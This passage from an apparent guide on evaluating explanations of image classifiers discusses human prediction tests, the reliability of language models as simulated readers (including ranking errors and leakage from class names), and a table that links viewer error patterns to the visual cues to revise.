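| Matching concepts | Viewers can recognise the pattern in a new image | The pictures look alike in some other respect |
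| Agreement between descriptions | Viewers read the pictures in the same way | They all make the same mistake |
| Ratings of clarity or trust | Viewers like the explanation or believe it | They are confident and wrong |

For most explanations, the best combination of tests is to ask viewers for predictions on conflicting pairs and then for a free description. The predictions show whether viewers can use what they learned, and the description helps explain their errors.

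### AI models as readers

Small tests with people are fairly cheap. Colin and colleagues paid each participant $1.40 for 21 predictions. Kim and colleagues spent $70 on one study with 50 people, and found that the time and expertise needed to design a study were a bigger obstacle than the payments. Gu and colleagues made a larger comparison, using an AI model instead of people to read the explanations. They collected 200,000 answers by testing five kinds of explanation on 40,000 pairs of photographs. Getting that many answers from people at the rate Colin's team paid would require about 9,500 participants and cost about $13,000. With an AI reader, a producer can try every combination of outline, caption and contrast in an afternoon.

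The results are useful only if the AI reader responds to the cues as people do. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated one user study with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions, though some models came closer than others. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) extended the comparison to 14 models and adapted versions of five user studies. The average correlation between the models' rankings of explanations and people's was 0.65, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

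That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. A random order of three correlates positively with the human order half of the time and is identical to it one time in six. In a study about teaching, 8 of the 14 models matched the human order exactly, which is much better than chance. In another study, about improving a classifier, two models had a correlation of −0.5 with the human order. None of the five studies involved explanations of an image classifier.

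Kenny and colleagues also work out when an AI reader will get the order right. Its scores can be wrong as long as they are wrong by similar amounts. If μ is the average human score for an explanation and ε is the AI reader's error for it, the order of explanations *i* and *j* is certain to stay the same when

|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|.

Suppose people get 80 per cent right with a contrast and 70 per cent with an outline. An AI reader that scores 10 points higher than people with both will still rank the contrast first. But if it scores 5 points higher with the contrast and 20 points higher with the outline, it will get 85 per cent with the contrast and 90 per cent with the outline, and the producer will choose the outline even though people do better with the contrast. Collecting more answers from the same AI reader will only make the wrong ranking more stable.

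An AI reader may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the answers of text classifiers. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so a model that always gave the correct label would score 50 per cent. On several collections of texts, a model scored above 70 per cent when it knew only the task and the class names. Explanations usually improved the score only a little. For a classifier of professions, one explanation method described "dentist" with words like "teeth", while another used words like "professor" that counted as evidence against the class. Both methods had the same average score.

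Hiding the class names created a different problem. Poché and colleagues added a dummy method that explained "Class 0" with only the word "surgeon". The word conveys nothing about how the classifier works, but the dummy method had the highest scores because the models could then label the texts by themselves. The caption "reddish breast" might have the same effect on an AI reader that has seen the robin class only as "A". The producer should therefore run the AI reader without the explanation, and again with only the word "robin", and discount any improvement that the word alone produces.

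AI readers can also show effects that people don't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a comparison with 156 published studies, in which language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant with people. A producer who tests twenty small changes to a caption on an AI reader may find several apparent improvements that no human viewer would notice.

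There is little direct evidence on whether AI models misread the same explanations of image classifiers as people do. Equal accuracy wouldn't show that they do, because if a person and a model each get 70 per cent of the pairs right but make their mistakes independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on only 58 per cent. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) describes a suitable procedure for charts, in which models answer the same questions as people, ten times each, and the researchers compare the patterns of errors. A similar comparison for units in image classifiers could use the more than 130,000 human answers released with *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, which include each person's confidence and response time.

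Until someone makes that comparison, AI readers are best used to narrow down a long list of versions. *Large Language Models* (2024), an economics paper, recommends collecting at least some human answers and supplementing them with simulated ones. For the robin, that could mean testing fifty versions on an AI reader and then the best three on people, with the conflicting pairs included in both tests.

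### From the error to the cue

The pattern of errors often suggests which cue to change. The producer should test the revised version on new viewers, because the earlier viewers have seen the pictures and may have worked out the answer.

| What viewers do | Likely cause | Cue to change |
|---|---|---|
| Get agreeing pairs right and conflicting ones wrong | They learned the rival feature | Add a contrast that changes only the intended feature, or remove the rival |
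| Point to the right region but name the wrong property | The marker encloses several features | Name the property in a caption, or show it altered |
| Expect a yellow breast to count when it doesn't | The contrast was too extreme | Add a version with a colour closer to the original |
| Get even the agreeing pairs wrong | They misread the colours of the map or the task | Add a legend and a practice example |
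| Predict typical images well and unusual ones badly | They misjudged the scope | State the scope, or add unusual examples |
| Do no better than the group without the cue | They overlooked the cue, or the feature was already obvious | Make the cue more visible, or leave it out |
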